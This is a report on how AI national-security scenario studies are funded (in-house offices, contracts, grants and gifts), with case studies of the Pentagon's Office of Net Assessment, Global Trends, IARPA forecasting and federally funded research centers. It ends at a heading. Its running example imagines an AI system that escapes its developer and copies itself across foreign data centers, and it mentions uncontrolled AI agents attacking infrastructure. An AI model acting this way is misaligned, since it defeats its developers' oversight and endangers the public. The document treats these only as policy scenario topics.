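# Who Funds National-Security Scenarios About AI, and How Funding Affects Their Findings

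## Who pays for AI security scenarios, and on what terms

A national-security scenario study is a way to test plans against one or more possible futures, which analysts describe in writing or officials play through as an exercise. Studies about AI cover questions such as what a government should do if software agents that nobody controls attack power and water systems, or how the military balance would shift if one country were the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

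Several governments publish guidance on writing scenarios. Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight office, defines scenarios as "descriptions of plausible alternative futures" and uses them to test common assumptions. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), from the British Government Office for Science, explains how to build them. A group lists the forces that matter most to a policy and whose outcomes are least certain, then uses two of them as the axes of a grid. The group describes and names a world for each of the four quadrants. In a study of AI and war, one axis might run from slow to fast technical progress and the other from close cooperation between the great powers to none. The worlds should be set at least five years ahead, and usually ten to twenty.

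Some studies also have people act out these narratives. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour exercise at RAND, a large American nonprofit research organization. The players acted as senior officials advising the president, first on a huge cyberattack of unknown origin and then, a week later in game time, on the news that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. From notes of the discussions, the researchers compiled what the players wished the government had ready, such as a response plan and backup systems for critical infrastructure. A study's sponsor, meaning whoever pays for it, usually hopes to get recommendations of this kind.

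The main users are officials who write strategy. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) described *Global Trends*, the best-known American series of long-range scenarios, as a framework for policymakers early in each administration and said it offered no specific prediction. Smith and colleagues also wrote for AI policy researchers and the public.

### Why the source of the money matters

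Scenarios cannot be checked against outcomes in the way that a cost estimate for a fighter jet or an inflation forecast can. GO-Science describes scenarios as "neither good nor bad, wrong nor right" and expects no single one to come true, though parts of several probably will. An analyst whose scenario for 2040 does not happen has therefore made no identifiable error. Showing that a scenario was useful is not much easier. GO-Science expects the benefits to be new ideas, or bad ideas that officials avoided, and concedes that it will be hard to prove afterwards that the futures work was responsible.

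A scenario's author has a lot of freedom, because there are always more possible scenarios than one exercise can hold. GO-Science calls choosing among them "as much art as science". The choice affects the advice, because the British method has participants assume that they live in a given future and then write three recommendations for it. In the RAND exercise, Smith and colleagues found that players favored very different and mutually incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI for the attack. An author who specifies the culprit therefore does a good deal to determine which responses players favor.

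Readers can check a scenario's technical claims, look for gaps in its reasoning and ask whether its advice would hold up in a different future. But these checks don't show why the author chose this future and left out others, so readers mostly have to rely on the author's independence for that. Some will rely on it too much. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) warns that people can mistake scenarios for predictions or forecasts.

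### One study, four ways to pay for it

A sponsor can have its own staff do the work, sign a contract with an outside organization, make a grant for a stated project, or give money that the recipient can spend as it chooses. To compare these arrangements, suppose that a sponsor wants a $400,000 study of a crisis in which an AI system has escaped its developer and is copying itself across foreign data centers. The sum is realistic, since RAND's *Giving Profiles* describes a grant of the same size for a study of housing vouchers. The study and everyone involved in it are invented, but the laws, contract clauses and cases below are real.

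#### The sponsor's own staff

In the first version, a defense department office writes the study itself, and most of the $400,000 goes to salaries. The office's director or the director's superiors choose the question. The superiors can read every draft and can withhold the finished study.

Something similar happened in 2025, when Tulsi Gabbard, as Director of National Intelligence, ended *Global Trends* after her team reviewed the draft of the next edition. Her office said the draft violated professional standards to push a political agenda at odds with the president's priorities. Former officials told The New York Times that she ended it because the draft's treatment of climate change as a threat had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. The accounts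 differ on the motive, but in both, the organization that paid for the work stopped it after reading the draft.

A Pentagon office's superiors also control its next year's funding through the Defense Department's budget. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the reassignment of everyone in the Office of Net Assessment, the small Pentagon office that compares military powers over the long term. He also cancelled related contracts in the same memo (Breaking Defense, *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, 2025). The Pentagon restored the office that October with a smaller budget.

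A government body can still leave authors free to reach conclusions it dislikes. The US Army's Strategic Studies Institute published a volume of security scenarios, Ronis (2010), *Vision Working Group Report and Scenarios*, under a policy that gave authors full academic freedom as long as they did not reveal classified information, endanger operations or misrepresent official policy.

#### A contract with a client

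In the second version, the department hires a research organization. American law distinguishes this from a grant by its purpose. Under a chapter of the United States Code, *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021), a federal agency must use a procurement contract when its main purpose is to acquire something for the government's direct benefit or use. The department is a customer, and it agrees on the research question with the contractor before work starts. According to RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements*, RAND's contracts set out the work, its stages or timeline, and the date the customer will have the final report. In the invented case, the department's officials get an outline, a briefing halfway through, and a full draft to comment on.

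Funders may also be able to block release. The DFARS clause *Disclosure of Information* (2016), a standard term from the Pentagon's contracting rules, bars a contractor from giving outsiders even unclassified information about the contract without written approval from the contracting officer, who manages it. The contractor must request approval at least ten business days before release. The rule exempts information that is already public and projects that the officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research, a category that excludes anything involving protected defense information. The Department of Transportation's TAR clause *Dissemination of Contract Information* (2022) is blunter, requiring written consent before a contractor publishes anything about the "results or conclusions" of its work.

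Clients who have the right to withhold a study may not use it often. RAND says most of its research is unclassified and free to read on its website. The department also exerts a less obvious pressure, because it will decide next year whether to buy another study and from whom.

#### A grant for a stated project

With a grant, researchers usually propose the AI-crisis study and a funder decides whether to fund it. Under the same chapter of the United States Code, an American agency should use a grant when it wants to support a public purpose and does not expect to be substantially involved in the work. If it does expect substantial involvement, it should use a cooperative agreement. The word "grant" on a federal award is therefore some evidence that the agency plans to limit its role in the research.

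That law does not govern private foundations, which write their own terms. RAND says the conditions on such grants may include performance requirements, limits on how RAND can use the money, and a right for the funder to take it back. In the invented case, the terms are mild. The researchers send a progress report after six months, show the funder a draft as a courtesy, and publish when they think the study is ready. The funder could block publication only if the grant agreement gave it that power, but it can reject next year's application without giving a reason.

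#### A gift left to the recipient's discretion

In the last version, a donor gives a research center $400,000, and the center's director decides to spend it on a study of the AI crisis. The donor first sees the study on publication day and cannot block its release. Organizations value such money because it pays for work that no client has ordered. RAND uses gifts and its endowment for projects "either too new or too urgent to attract traditional client support", and its *Philanthropically Supported Research* credits donors with enabling RAND to take on controversial topics.

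Donors often restrict how their gifts can be used. Of the $96.7 million in contributions that RAND recorded in the fiscal year ending September 2025, $71.9 million carried donor restrictions, which can limit when RAND may spend the money or what it may spend it on. A director given money for "research on AI" would still choose the research question, but a restriction to "research on AI systems that escape control" would largely determine it.

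The donor also decides whether to give again, which can matter a great deal to an organization with few donors. At the end of September 2025, one donor accounted for about 68 percent of the money donors had promised RAND but not yet paid.

RAND uses all of the external arrangements, so its accounts indicate their relative size at one large organization. In fiscal 2025 it earned $335.0 million from contracts and similar exchanges and $91.2 million from grants. It also received $96.7 million in contributions, nearly three times the previous year's figure. These sums cover every subject RAND studies, from schools to nuclear deterrence, and AI scenarios are a small part of them.

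### The main groups of payers

Defense departments and intelligence agencies pay through their own budgets and through contracts, and often the same office does both. The Office of Net Assessment, for example, had only a dozen or so staff but a research budget of roughly $20 million, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS (2025)), a Washington think tank. Philanthropies pay through grants and gifts. AI-risk funders, which give mainly to reduce the danger of catastrophe from advanced AI, are prominent among them. One is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. People who made fortunes in technology give in their own names or through foundations. AI companies and arms makers also provide funding, and they stand to gain or lose from the policies that the analysts examine. RAND also lists allied governments, international organizations and universities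 among its sponsors. Research organizations pay for some studies themselves, out of endowments and operating income.

### Three claims about a funded study

Someone who objects to a study's funding may mean that the sponsor chose the question, that the sponsor changed the answer, or that the study looks compromised. People often switch between these claims, although each needs different evidence.

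Sponsors often choose the research question, and this is often harmless because a client has to say what it wants to know. RAND states openly that requests from clients and grantmakers largely drive its topics. A contract or a call for proposals is enough to prove that a sponsor chose the question. These choices can still do harm across a whole field, through what researchers call perspective filtering. If ten funders pay for studies of escaped AI and one pays for studies of faulty AI in command systems, policymakers will read far more about escaped AI, even if every author was scrupulous.

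A claim that a sponsor changed a study's findings needs evidence about that particular study. For example, if the draft of the $400,000 study had advised the government to build backup power systems, and the final version advised it to license AI developers after the funder commented, then the two drafts, the comments or the testimony of someone who was there would be evidence. Even then, the funder might have spotted a real mistake, so the reasons for the change matter too. Self-censorship, where an analyst softens a view in advance for fear of the funder's reaction, is harder to detect because it may leave no earlier draft. A match between a funder's opinions and a study's findings doesn't prove interference either, since the funder may have picked people who already agreed with it.

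A study's funding can make it look compromised even if nobody changed the text. How it looks depends on how much money the payer gave, what the payer stood to gain, and whether readers could find out. Most research organizations respond by naming who paid in a funding statement in the report. Smith and colleagues list the donors behind the RAND exercise, several of them AI-risk funders, and state that the center initiated the research independently and that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations. If that is accurate, no donor set the question for this exercise or changed the answer. The statement does less to improve appearances, because readers who already doubt RAND's independence have little reason to take RAND's word for it.

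## Pentagon and intelligence offices that study the long-range future

When a government's own staff write a study, the government clearly pays for it, but it is harder to find out how much freedom the staff have. Two American offices have left an unusually full public record: the Office of Net Assessment (ONA) in the Pentagon and the Strategic Futures Group in the National Intelligence Council (NIC). The NIC writes joint assessments for the American intelligence agencies, and the Strategic Futures Group produced its *Global Trends* reports. The Trump administration closed both offices in 2025 and later reopened ONA on a smaller scale.

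### How the Office of Net Assessment works

A net assessment compares the two sides of a possible war, usually the United States and its strongest rival, to judge which way the balance is moving. ONA has produced these comparisons since 1973. Before its closure, the office cost $10 million to $20 million a year, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report. That was at most one dollar in every 42,000 of the Pentagon's annual budget of about $850 billion.

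The director of the Office of Net Assessment (ONA) advised the defense secretary and deputy secretary directly. Andrew Krepinevich, a strategist who once worked at ONA, defends the office in *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust*. He explains that it was instructed to send its findings straight to senior leaders so that the rest of the department could not block them or water them down. Andrew Marshall, the founding director, ran the office until January 2015 and told his staff, "We're here to inform, not to please." James Baker, a retired Air Force officer, succeeded him that May.

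This arrangement protected ONA from most of the Pentagon but left it very dependent on the secretary of defense. Its influence rose and fell with the secretary's priorities and his relationship with the director. Donald Rumsfeld relied heavily on Marshall in the early 2000s. Ashton Carter wanted more work on near-term threats, and Baker's appointment reflected this, according to a Washington Post report cited by Breaking Defense. In 2016 ONA planned a study of how the military would handle a long war against China or Russia. Carter was surprised, because the Obama administration was avoiding the language of strategic competition with either country. A less patient secretary could have stopped the study, but Krepinevich writes that Carter approved it.

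Over the decades ONA ran thousands of war games, often with the armed services or think tanks, and produced many studies. Much of this work was highly classified. The political scientist Eliot Cohen, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, wrote that some products went to only one or two readers.

### One commission, from proposal to payment

ONA buys outside research through broad agency announcements, public notices that list an agency's interests and invite proposals. The contractor's own proposal becomes the statement of work, the document that defines what the contractor must do. In an ordinary contract, the Defense Department writes that document.

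DoD OIG (2019), a review by the Pentagon's inspector general, gives the clearest account of how this works in practice. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, requested it after allegations that ONA contracts had supported partisan politics or wasteful projects. The review examined four contracts, worth just over $1 million in total, that Professor Stefan Halper received between 2012 and 2016. They paid for five studies, two of them under the last contract.

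The 2014 contract came closest to a scenario study. Halper proposed to describe China in 2030 by examining nine topics, including whether Beijing could keep increasing its military budget and whether demographic change would leave it short of recruits for a high-tech force. ONA's analysts rated the proposal on its likely value to the office and on Halper's experience, past performance and ability to manage the project. Marshall and the office's acquisition officer then decided to fund it, and a separate Pentagon purchasing service signed the contract in July 2014.

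Halper owed ONA three products at $68,000 each: a summary of interviews and discussions from Japan, nine papers by outside experts, and a final report. He delivered all three on time between December 2014 and July 2015 and billed for the full $204,000. ONA's staff told the inspector general that they review a study's content when it arrives but do not check it against the statement of work.

That habit mattered because Halper had promised many interviews in his proposals. The statement of work for the China study called for about 20 formal ones. DoD OIG counted the footnotes in the work he delivered and looked for any that cited an interview he had conducted.

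| Year of award | Subject | Contract price | Footnotes | Footnotes citing Halper's interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | China's use of psychological, media and legal warfare | $197,626 | 461 | 11 |
| 2014 | China in 2030 | $204,000 | 595 | 1 |
| 2015 | Russian-Chinese collaboration against the United States | $244,960 | 851 | 0 |
| 2016 | Effects of China's slowing economy on India and other South Asian countries | $411,575 | 348 | 0 |

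Twelve footnotes out of 2,255 is very few, but it doesn't prove that Halper skipped the interviews. People who talk to a Pentagon contractor may not want to be cited, and his 2012 study stated that he had interviewed 69 people. But ONA had no evidence either way, and its staff could not show that the senior officials Halper listed as contributors to the India study had contributed anything. They said the gaps were not unique to Halper, because they did not ask contractors for proof of interviews or travel. They cared more about the information in a study than about where the contractor got it.

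Halper billed ONA for travel to India, England and Japan under the 2016 contract, and his own documents showed that a third party had paid part of the cost of the Japan trip. ONA's staff could not identify the third party. The sum was probably small, but an office that commissions research on Asian security would normally want to know who else is paying its researcher to travel there.

Halper and ONA both influenced the topics of his contracts. Halper wrote the research questions, and ONA decided which of his proposals to buy. A director who preferred studies of China could shape the research by funding those proposals and rejecting the rest, without editing any of them.

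Readers cannot tell from the review whether ONA ever influenced Halper's conclusions, because the inspector general was answering Grassley's questions about approvals, deliverables, prices and legality. The files would have helped little, since for three of the four contracts they held no record of communication with Halper, although ONA's staff said they had been in touch with him throughout. Any comments on his drafts are missing from those files, which also makes it hard for the office to prove that it did not interfere with its authors' work.

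In May 2019 the inspector general recommended that ONA keep complete contract files and records of every communication, check that interviews took place, and demand travel receipts before paying. ONA's staff replied that they were already improving their practices.

### The dispute over the office's record

The inspector general followed with a larger evaluation, covering 20 contracts, in January 2022. Grassley (2022) summarized the results in a speech to the Senate, *Office of Net Assessment*. ONA and an office that supported its contracting had wrongly approved $9.8 million in invoices because of poor oversight. ONA could not verify that it had received $4.1 million worth of services as described in the statements of work. Its staff had also performed oversight duties that they should not have, and some files lacked signed contracts.

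Grassley contrasted these findings with a February 2020 letter in which Baker, ONA's director, told him that ONA reviewed all deliverables for consistency with the statement of work. ONA's staff had told the inspector general the opposite a year earlier. Grassley called Baker's statement "absolutely false," though Baker may have been describing a practice that began after the 2019 review.

Grassley's more serious charge was that ONA had stopped doing its job. He said the law required an annual net assessment, but by the director's own account in 2018, the office had not produced one since 2007. He called ONA a slush fund for irrelevant and political research. The inspector general's 2022 evaluation described ONA as producing highly classified net assessments, but Grassley disputed this. The two sides may have meant different things by "net assessment", since a study of one weakness in the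 American arsenal is useful to a secretary without being a full comparison of two militaries. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without seeing the documents.

Krepinevich judges the office by its findings, and his examples are good. In the 1970s the CIA believed that the Soviet Union had a much larger military than the United States but spent about the same share of its economy on it, roughly 6 percent. If that was right, the Soviet Union stood to gain from a long competition. ONA did its own assessment and concluded that the Soviet share was far higher. The CIA later raised its estimate to between 16 and 18 percent, and Krepinevich writes that Soviet data from after the Cold War pointed to an even higher figure.

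Krepinevich also credits ONA with part of the case for reviving the B-1 bomber, which President Carter had cancelled in 1977. The office's analysts pointed out that Soviet leaders were obsessed with air attack and would respond to a new bomber by spending heavily on air defense. American analysts later estimated that the Soviet Union had spent about ten times as much on air defense as the United States had spent on bombers. Krepinevich also says that ONA was already advising defense leaders in 1987 to shift their attention from a declining Soviet Union to China. The 2016 study of a long war warned of shortages in munitions, rare-earth metals and skilled labor six years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine exposed some of these shortages.

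These cases are decent evidence that ONA could reach conclusions the rest of the government disliked, but weaker evidence of how often it was right. Krepinevich, a former ONA staff member, chose the successes, and any failures may still be classified. One of the achievements he lists is "Archipelagic Defense," a plan for protecting allies off the Chinese coast that he publicly supported. His examples also mostly show ONA disagreeing with the CIA, the armed services or conventional opinion in Washington. They provide less evidence of what happened when it disagreed with the secretary, who was its sponsor for the purposes of this report.

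Other critics complained that ONA neglected the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan in favor of distant threats. Its defenders would answer that the office was meant to study distant threats. It took on risky research that others in the Pentagon were unlikely to attempt, and much of that research had no immediate use.

### What classification hides about AI

It is difficult to say how much of ONA's money went to studies of AI. None of Halper's five studies was about AI, nor were two papers that Grassley (2025) singled out as irrelevant in a letter to Hegseth. One was a 2009 workshop report on Americans as "a warlike people," which attributed American belligerence partly to Scotch-Irish culture. The other examined Vladimir Putin's movement patterns and neurological development.

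Budget papers also show that ONA had a small budget line for analyzing technology, separate from its main research money. That line received $3.4 million in 2024 and $2.9 million in 2025. HigherGov's *ODNA Technology and Resource Analysis*, a commercial summary of those papers, describes work on revolutionary advances in the biosciences and new analysis in "information-related areas," which might or might not include AI. The office was already involved with military computing in 1988, when it brought together a commission whose members included Kissinger and the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter. Krepinevich reports that the commission expected better sensors, precision weapons and rapidly improving computing power to produce a far more effective way of fighting. American forces demonstrated much of this approach in the Gulf War in 1991.

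Together, these records cover only a small part of what ONA bought, so the absence of AI from them means very little. A full list of contracts would answer the question. In January 2020, Grassley asked for one that gave the title and cost of every project over the previous five years and showed which were classified. ONA sent him a list the next month but classified all of it. When he asked the office to declassify the list, it replied that Baker still judged that the list should stay secret.

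Some of that secrecy is defensible, because a complete list of titles would show Beijing which weaknesses the Pentagon was worried about. Secrecy is harder to defend for old projects, and for contractors' names and prices. The inspector general had already sent Grassley the subjects and prices of Halper's contracts in a letter that is now public.

Classifying the list also hides any perspective filtering in the office's choices. If ONA had paid for many studies of Chinese military AI and none of accidents involving American systems, the public and most of Congress would have no way to find out. Such patterns are hard to measure even among foundations that publish their grants, and only insiders can measure them in a classified program.

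### Closure and partial return

Defense Secretary William Cohen had considered moving ONA from the Pentagon to the National War College in 1997, and one of his successors, Chuck Hagel, had explored closing it in 2013. Krepinevich writes that both men were new to the job and that former officials talked them out of it. Six former defense secretaries from both parties wrote to Hagel in support of the office.

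On February 7, 2025, Grassley wrote to Hegseth that he was still concerned about financial waste at ONA and asked for every net assessment since 2007. On March 13, before any such campaign could start, Hegseth signed the memo that broke up the office. The memo also gave the deputy secretary 30 days to produce a plan for rebuilding ONA in a form "consistent with" Hegseth's priorities.

A Pentagon spokesman said the decision would focus resources on the most pressing national security challenges and maintain accountability and efficiency. Senator Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, called it "shortsighted." Thomas Mahnken, a former Pentagon strategist who leads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, said the United States was discarding a Cold War tool just as it entered a period resembling a cold war. *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), published by the Singaporean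 research institute RSIS, warned that the closure would turn the Pentagon toward short-term priorities and weaken its analysis of Chinese strategy. Some of the protest came from a field that stood to lose money, since Breaking Defense expected the cancelled contracts to affect several Washington think tanks.

Nothing in the public accounts links the closure to a particular finding, and Hegseth could reasonably have acted on Grassley's well-documented complaints about waste. But the order to rebuild the office also tied its work to the secretary's existing priorities. Krepinevich heard from a source familiar with the office that ONA was already working on seven of Hegseth's 17 top priorities. His larger objection was that an office designed to challenge its superiors' assumptions loses much of its value if those superiors set its agenda.

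When Hegseth restored the office in October 2025, The Washington Post reported that he had also downgraded it. Its standing since then is unclear. In August 2026, the Pentagon's historical list of senior posts, Department of Defense (2026), still listed the office and the director's position as disestablished by Hegseth on March 13, 2025. It included no successor to Baker and no reference to the restoration. This may be because the restored office no longer has a director of the old rank. The same list places another post among the former positions, with a note that an October 2025 memo removed its holder's status as a principal staff assistant, a status ONA's director used to have. If the same happened to ONA, the office has survived without the direct access to the secretary that Krepinevich considered essential.

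### *Global Trends* and the draft that stayed secret

The Office of Net Assessment wrote mostly for a few senior officials, while the National Intelligence Council's Strategic Futures Group wrote for the public. The council published the first *Global Trends* report in 1997 and six more by 2021, roughly one for each presidential term.

The 2021 edition, *Global Trends 2040*, starts with forces that its team could project with some confidence, in demography, the environment, economics and technology. It then considers how societies, governments and the international system might respond. Three uncertainties shaped the scenarios: how severe global problems would become, how countries and other actors would deal with each other, and what governments would prioritize. The team also consulted people outside government, including students, business leaders and civil society groups in several parts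 of the world. The report describes five possible worlds, including one in which open democracies led by the United States revive and another in which the world breaks up into self-sufficient blocs.

The NIC presented the work as its own view, with a notice that it was neither the coordinated position of the intelligence agencies nor a statement of American policy. This gave the NIC some room to depart from official opinion, which it had used before. In the last months of George W. Bush's presidency, his administration let the NIC publish the 2008 edition, which forecast that the United States would become less dominant.

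The 2021 edition, *Global Trends 2040*, treated AI mainly as one technology among several. It projected that AI would spread into health care, transport, education and most other parts of life by 2040. It distinguished narrow AI, which solves specific problems, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it described as a system that might one day match or exceed a human's capacity to understand and learn. It also included "runaway AI" in a short list of man-made threats to life on a global scale, alongside engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. But none of its five scenarios centered on a machine escaping human control or a country winning a race to build AGI. Climate change had a much larger role. In the scenario "Tragedy and Mobilization," climate events and environmental damage cause a global food catastrophe, and a coalition led by the European Union and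 China pushes through sweeping reforms.

The next edition was due in 2025. That August, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced a reorganization that her office said would cut its staff by more than 40 percent and save over $700 million a year. The reorganization included closing the Strategic Futures Group, which had written the draft.

Her office said the draft breached professional standards and pushed an agenda opposed to the president's priorities. Pushing an agenda and conflicting with the president's priorities are separate complaints. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the standards for American intelligence analysis, requires analysts to be objective and independent of political considerations, and their judgments must not serve a particular agenda or policy. If the draft distorted the evidence to promote climate policy, it broke that rule, and comparing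 it with its sources could show this. But an analyst who concludes that a danger is growing does not breach the directive just because the president has other priorities, and suppressing the conclusion for that reason would itself conflict with the directive.

Gabbard's office announced its verdict without releasing the draft, so readers could not check the first complaint. The 2021 edition treated climate change as a major force and built a scenario around it, so a chapter on the subject in 2025 would probably have been normal for the series. That makes it plausible that the office's real objection was to the climate material, as former officials told The New York Times, though the draft may still have been badly argued. Either way, few cases in this field offer such direct evidence of a sponsor acting against a finding.

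### Forecasts that a sponsor can score

Gabbard's office also oversaw the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which pays outside researchers to develop tools and methods for the intelligence agencies. IARPA spent some of its money on finding out who is good at predicting events, a problem that scenario writers mostly avoid.

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA ran a forecasting tournament through a program called Aggregative Contingent Estimation. It funded five research teams, asked them for probabilities on questions with clear answers and deadlines, such as whether a leader would leave office by a certain date, and scored their forecasts. A standard measure is the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave an event an 80 percent chance scores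 (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and squaring the difference makes confident mistakes count heavily.

The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, a group of volunteer forecasters led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that the project beat a control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second. IARPA then dropped the other teams.

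A sponsor in a tournament like this still has plenty of influence over the questions, and IARPA could have left out any subject that embarrassed the government. It had much less influence over the answers, because anyone with the data could calculate a team's score once the team had recorded a probability and the deadline had passed. IARPA's decision to drop four of the five teams was severe, but it was based on a published standard that all five had known in advance.

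The method doesn't transfer easily to scenarios about AI in 2040, since most tournament questions close within about a year. Scenarios also make claims about what would follow if something happened, and researchers can't rerun history to check them. A later IARPA program, FOCUS, tried to get around this by asking forecasters about simulated worlds, including ones from the strategy game *Civilization V*, which researchers could rerun with one condition changed. Skill at a computer game may be a poor predictor of skill at imagining a real crisis, but the reruns gave "what if" claims a correct answer that did not depend on the sponsor's opinion.

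### What an owner can stop

When a foundation without a veto dislikes a draft, the researchers keep their text and their jobs, and they can look for another funder or publish without one.

The 2025 *Global Trends* had none of these options. The government owned the draft and employed its writers in the Strategic Futures Group. American intelligence officers must also submit writing related to their work for official review before they publish it, even after they leave, so the writers could not simply take the manuscript to a university press. British and Canadian foresight offices also belong to the governments they advise, but the research centers that serve the Pentagon under long-term agreements at least employ their own staff.

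Some suppressed work has become public. Politico reported on the Putin study in 2015, and the Pentagon's online reading room includes the report on warlike Americans among documents released through litigation. But the freedom of information law generally lets agencies withhold drafts from their internal deliberations until the drafts are 25 years old. Congress can press for more, but Grassley spent years asking ONA for a list of its contracts, even though he chaired powerful committees.

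An owner can also prevent future studies by closing the office that would write them. If a foundation stops funding AI scenarios, another may take over, but no private donor can replace an office with access to classified intelligence and a direct line to the defense secretary. When Gabbard closed the Strategic Futures Group, she stopped one draft and removed the team that would have written the next edition, which would probably have given AI a much larger part than the 2021 edition did.

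## Federally funded research centers and their government sponsors

The Pentagon also commissions studies from federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), private organizations that work with it almost as closely as its own staff do. A contractor, usually a nonprofit or a university, runs each center under a long-term agreement with a federal agency. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026) counts 41 centers, which did more than $31 billion of federally funded research in fiscal 2024. Of these, 26 are laboratories that develop technology and five help agencies engineer complex systems. The other ten are study and analysis centers, which advise on policy and strategy and are best suited to scenario work.

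The model for federally funded research centers dates from the Second World War, when the government needed scientists it could not easily recruit as civil servants. The centers still appeal to the government largely because, as contractors, they are exempt from many federal limits on pay and hiring.

### What the rule gives a center and what it demands

Section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, reserves federally funded research and development centers for long-term needs that an agency's own staff and ordinary contractors cannot meet as effectively. A center gets unusual access to government employees, facilities and data, including sensitive information and companies' trade secrets. In return, it must work in the public interest with "objectivity and independence," avoid organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully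 to its sponsor. It may not use its access to compete with private firms.

This access is valuable to anyone writing about future wars. *Federal Research* (2019), by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes a 2016 Army study of how long-term budget trends would affect the force, for which the researchers needed to know the department's defense planning scenarios. The Army gave the job to its own center at RAND, partly because that knowledge would have given a commercial contractor an unfair advantage. An author writing about Chinese military AI without such access has to guess what the Pentagon already assumes.

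A written sponsoring agreement specifies the center's mission, whether it may work for anyone else, and how the relationship would end. The Federal Acquisition Regulation limits each agreement to five years, renewable after a review. In the review, the sponsor considers whether it still needs the center and whether someone else could do the work, and the head of the agency decides whether to renew. Renewal can become routine. Gallo notes that one Energy Department laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964.

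The Pentagon's more detailed rules, *DoD Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC) Program* (2018), require the review to assess the center's ability to stay objective and independent. This arrangement is odd because the sponsor is judging the center's independence from the sponsor itself, as well as from others.

The same rules are much stricter about money from sources other than the sponsor. A center may do no commercial work, and it needs its sponsor's permission to work for anyone outside the department. Its parent organization may work for public bodies and nonprofits but normally not for companies, although universities have more freedom. Employees who can influence findings generally have to report any holding above $15,000 in a single company. For example, a researcher with $20,000 of shares in a chipmaker would have to declare them, and an ethics office would check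 for a conflict with the work.

None of this reduces a center's dependence on the Pentagon. Defense officials told GAO that their degree of control over a center's business affairs helps to limit conflicts of interest. That argument is reasonable for conflicts involving arms makers and AI companies, but it doesn't apply when the study is about the department itself.

### The centers that matter for AI

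| Center | Operator | Primary sponsor in the Pentagon | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Defense Research Institute (NDRI) | RAND | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment | Study and analysis |
| Center for Naval Analyses | CNA | Assistant secretary of the Navy for research, development and acquisition | Study and analysis |
| Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) | IDA | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment | Study and analysis |
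| National Security Engineering Center | MITRE | Under secretary for research and engineering | Systems engineering |
| Lincoln Laboratory | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Under secretary for research and engineering | Laboratory |

The first three are the most likely to study how AI could change a war or a military balance. MITRE's center and Lincoln Laboratory mainly do technical work, which strategists need to keep their scenarios technically feasible. RAND also runs study centers for the Army and the Air Force.

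The Pentagon uses "sponsor" in two senses. The primary sponsor manages the center as a whole, while a "work sponsor" requests a particular study and secures the funding. NDRI has many work sponsors. RAND's *About NSRD* lists the defense secretary's office, the Joint Staff, the Navy, the Marine Corps and the defense intelligence agencies among the institute's sponsors. The RAND division that runs NDRI also works for philanthropic foundations, but that work falls outside the federal center and its rules.

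### How a study comes about at NDRI

Suppose a policy office in the Pentagon wants NDRI to do the hypothetical $400,000 study of an escaped AI system. The office, as work sponsor, writes a project description that sets out the question, research design, method, schedule and products. It may talk to NDRI's researchers while drafting, and a good researcher can then improve a badly framed question. The office must also explain why a federally funded research center should do the work.

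The primary sponsor must then approve the project before it goes on contract. Officials check that the study fits NDRI's mission and expertise and that NDRI has enough staff time left. Congress caps that time in "staff years of technical effort," each equal to 1,810 paid hours. In fiscal 2018 the Pentagon committed about $380 million to its five study centers under a ceiling of 1,125 staff years, according to GAO. That is roughly $338,000 per staff year, so $400,000 would buy little more than one person's work for a year.

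The ceiling gives the primary sponsor a lot of influence over which studies happen. The Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)* reports that requests traditionally far exceed the permitted staff years. An official choosing between a study of the escaped AI and one of submarine maintenance may have good reasons to choose the submarines. If officials make the same choice every year, the result is perspective filtering.

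Once work begins, the office appoints a monitor who stays with the project to the end. The monitor tracks progress, passes on concerns and checks that the work meets the office's requirements, which gives the office many chances to comment on emerging findings and drafts. The Department of Defense instruction gives the office no right to dictate findings, but it sets out no procedure for settling a disagreement over them. The outcome of a disagreement therefore depends largely on whether NDRI's managers will back a researcher against the office funding the work.

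After the study, the work sponsor helps the primary sponsor assess the center's performance through a questionnaire. The primary sponsor also grades the center every year on technical quality, responsiveness, value and timeliness. A researcher who tells an office that its favorite program is dangerous could score well on quality but badly on responsiveness.

Publication requires another set of approvals. Each sponsoring agreement must describe how prepublication review works. Under the Pentagon's general release rules, reviewers look for classified facts and other protected information, such as a weakness in a military network or a company's trade secrets. The department calls the process "security and policy review," so reviewers may also object that a passage conflicts with official policy. Reviewers can remove a network's location without affecting a scenario's argument, but if they remove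 the reason the network fails, readers can no longer judge whether the crisis is plausible.

The Pentagon requires centers to send their results to its technical library, except for top secret work and a few other sensitive categories. Officials in other offices may therefore find a study that was never made public, even if its sponsor would have preferred to ignore it.

### RAND's verdict on the Pentagon's readiness for AI

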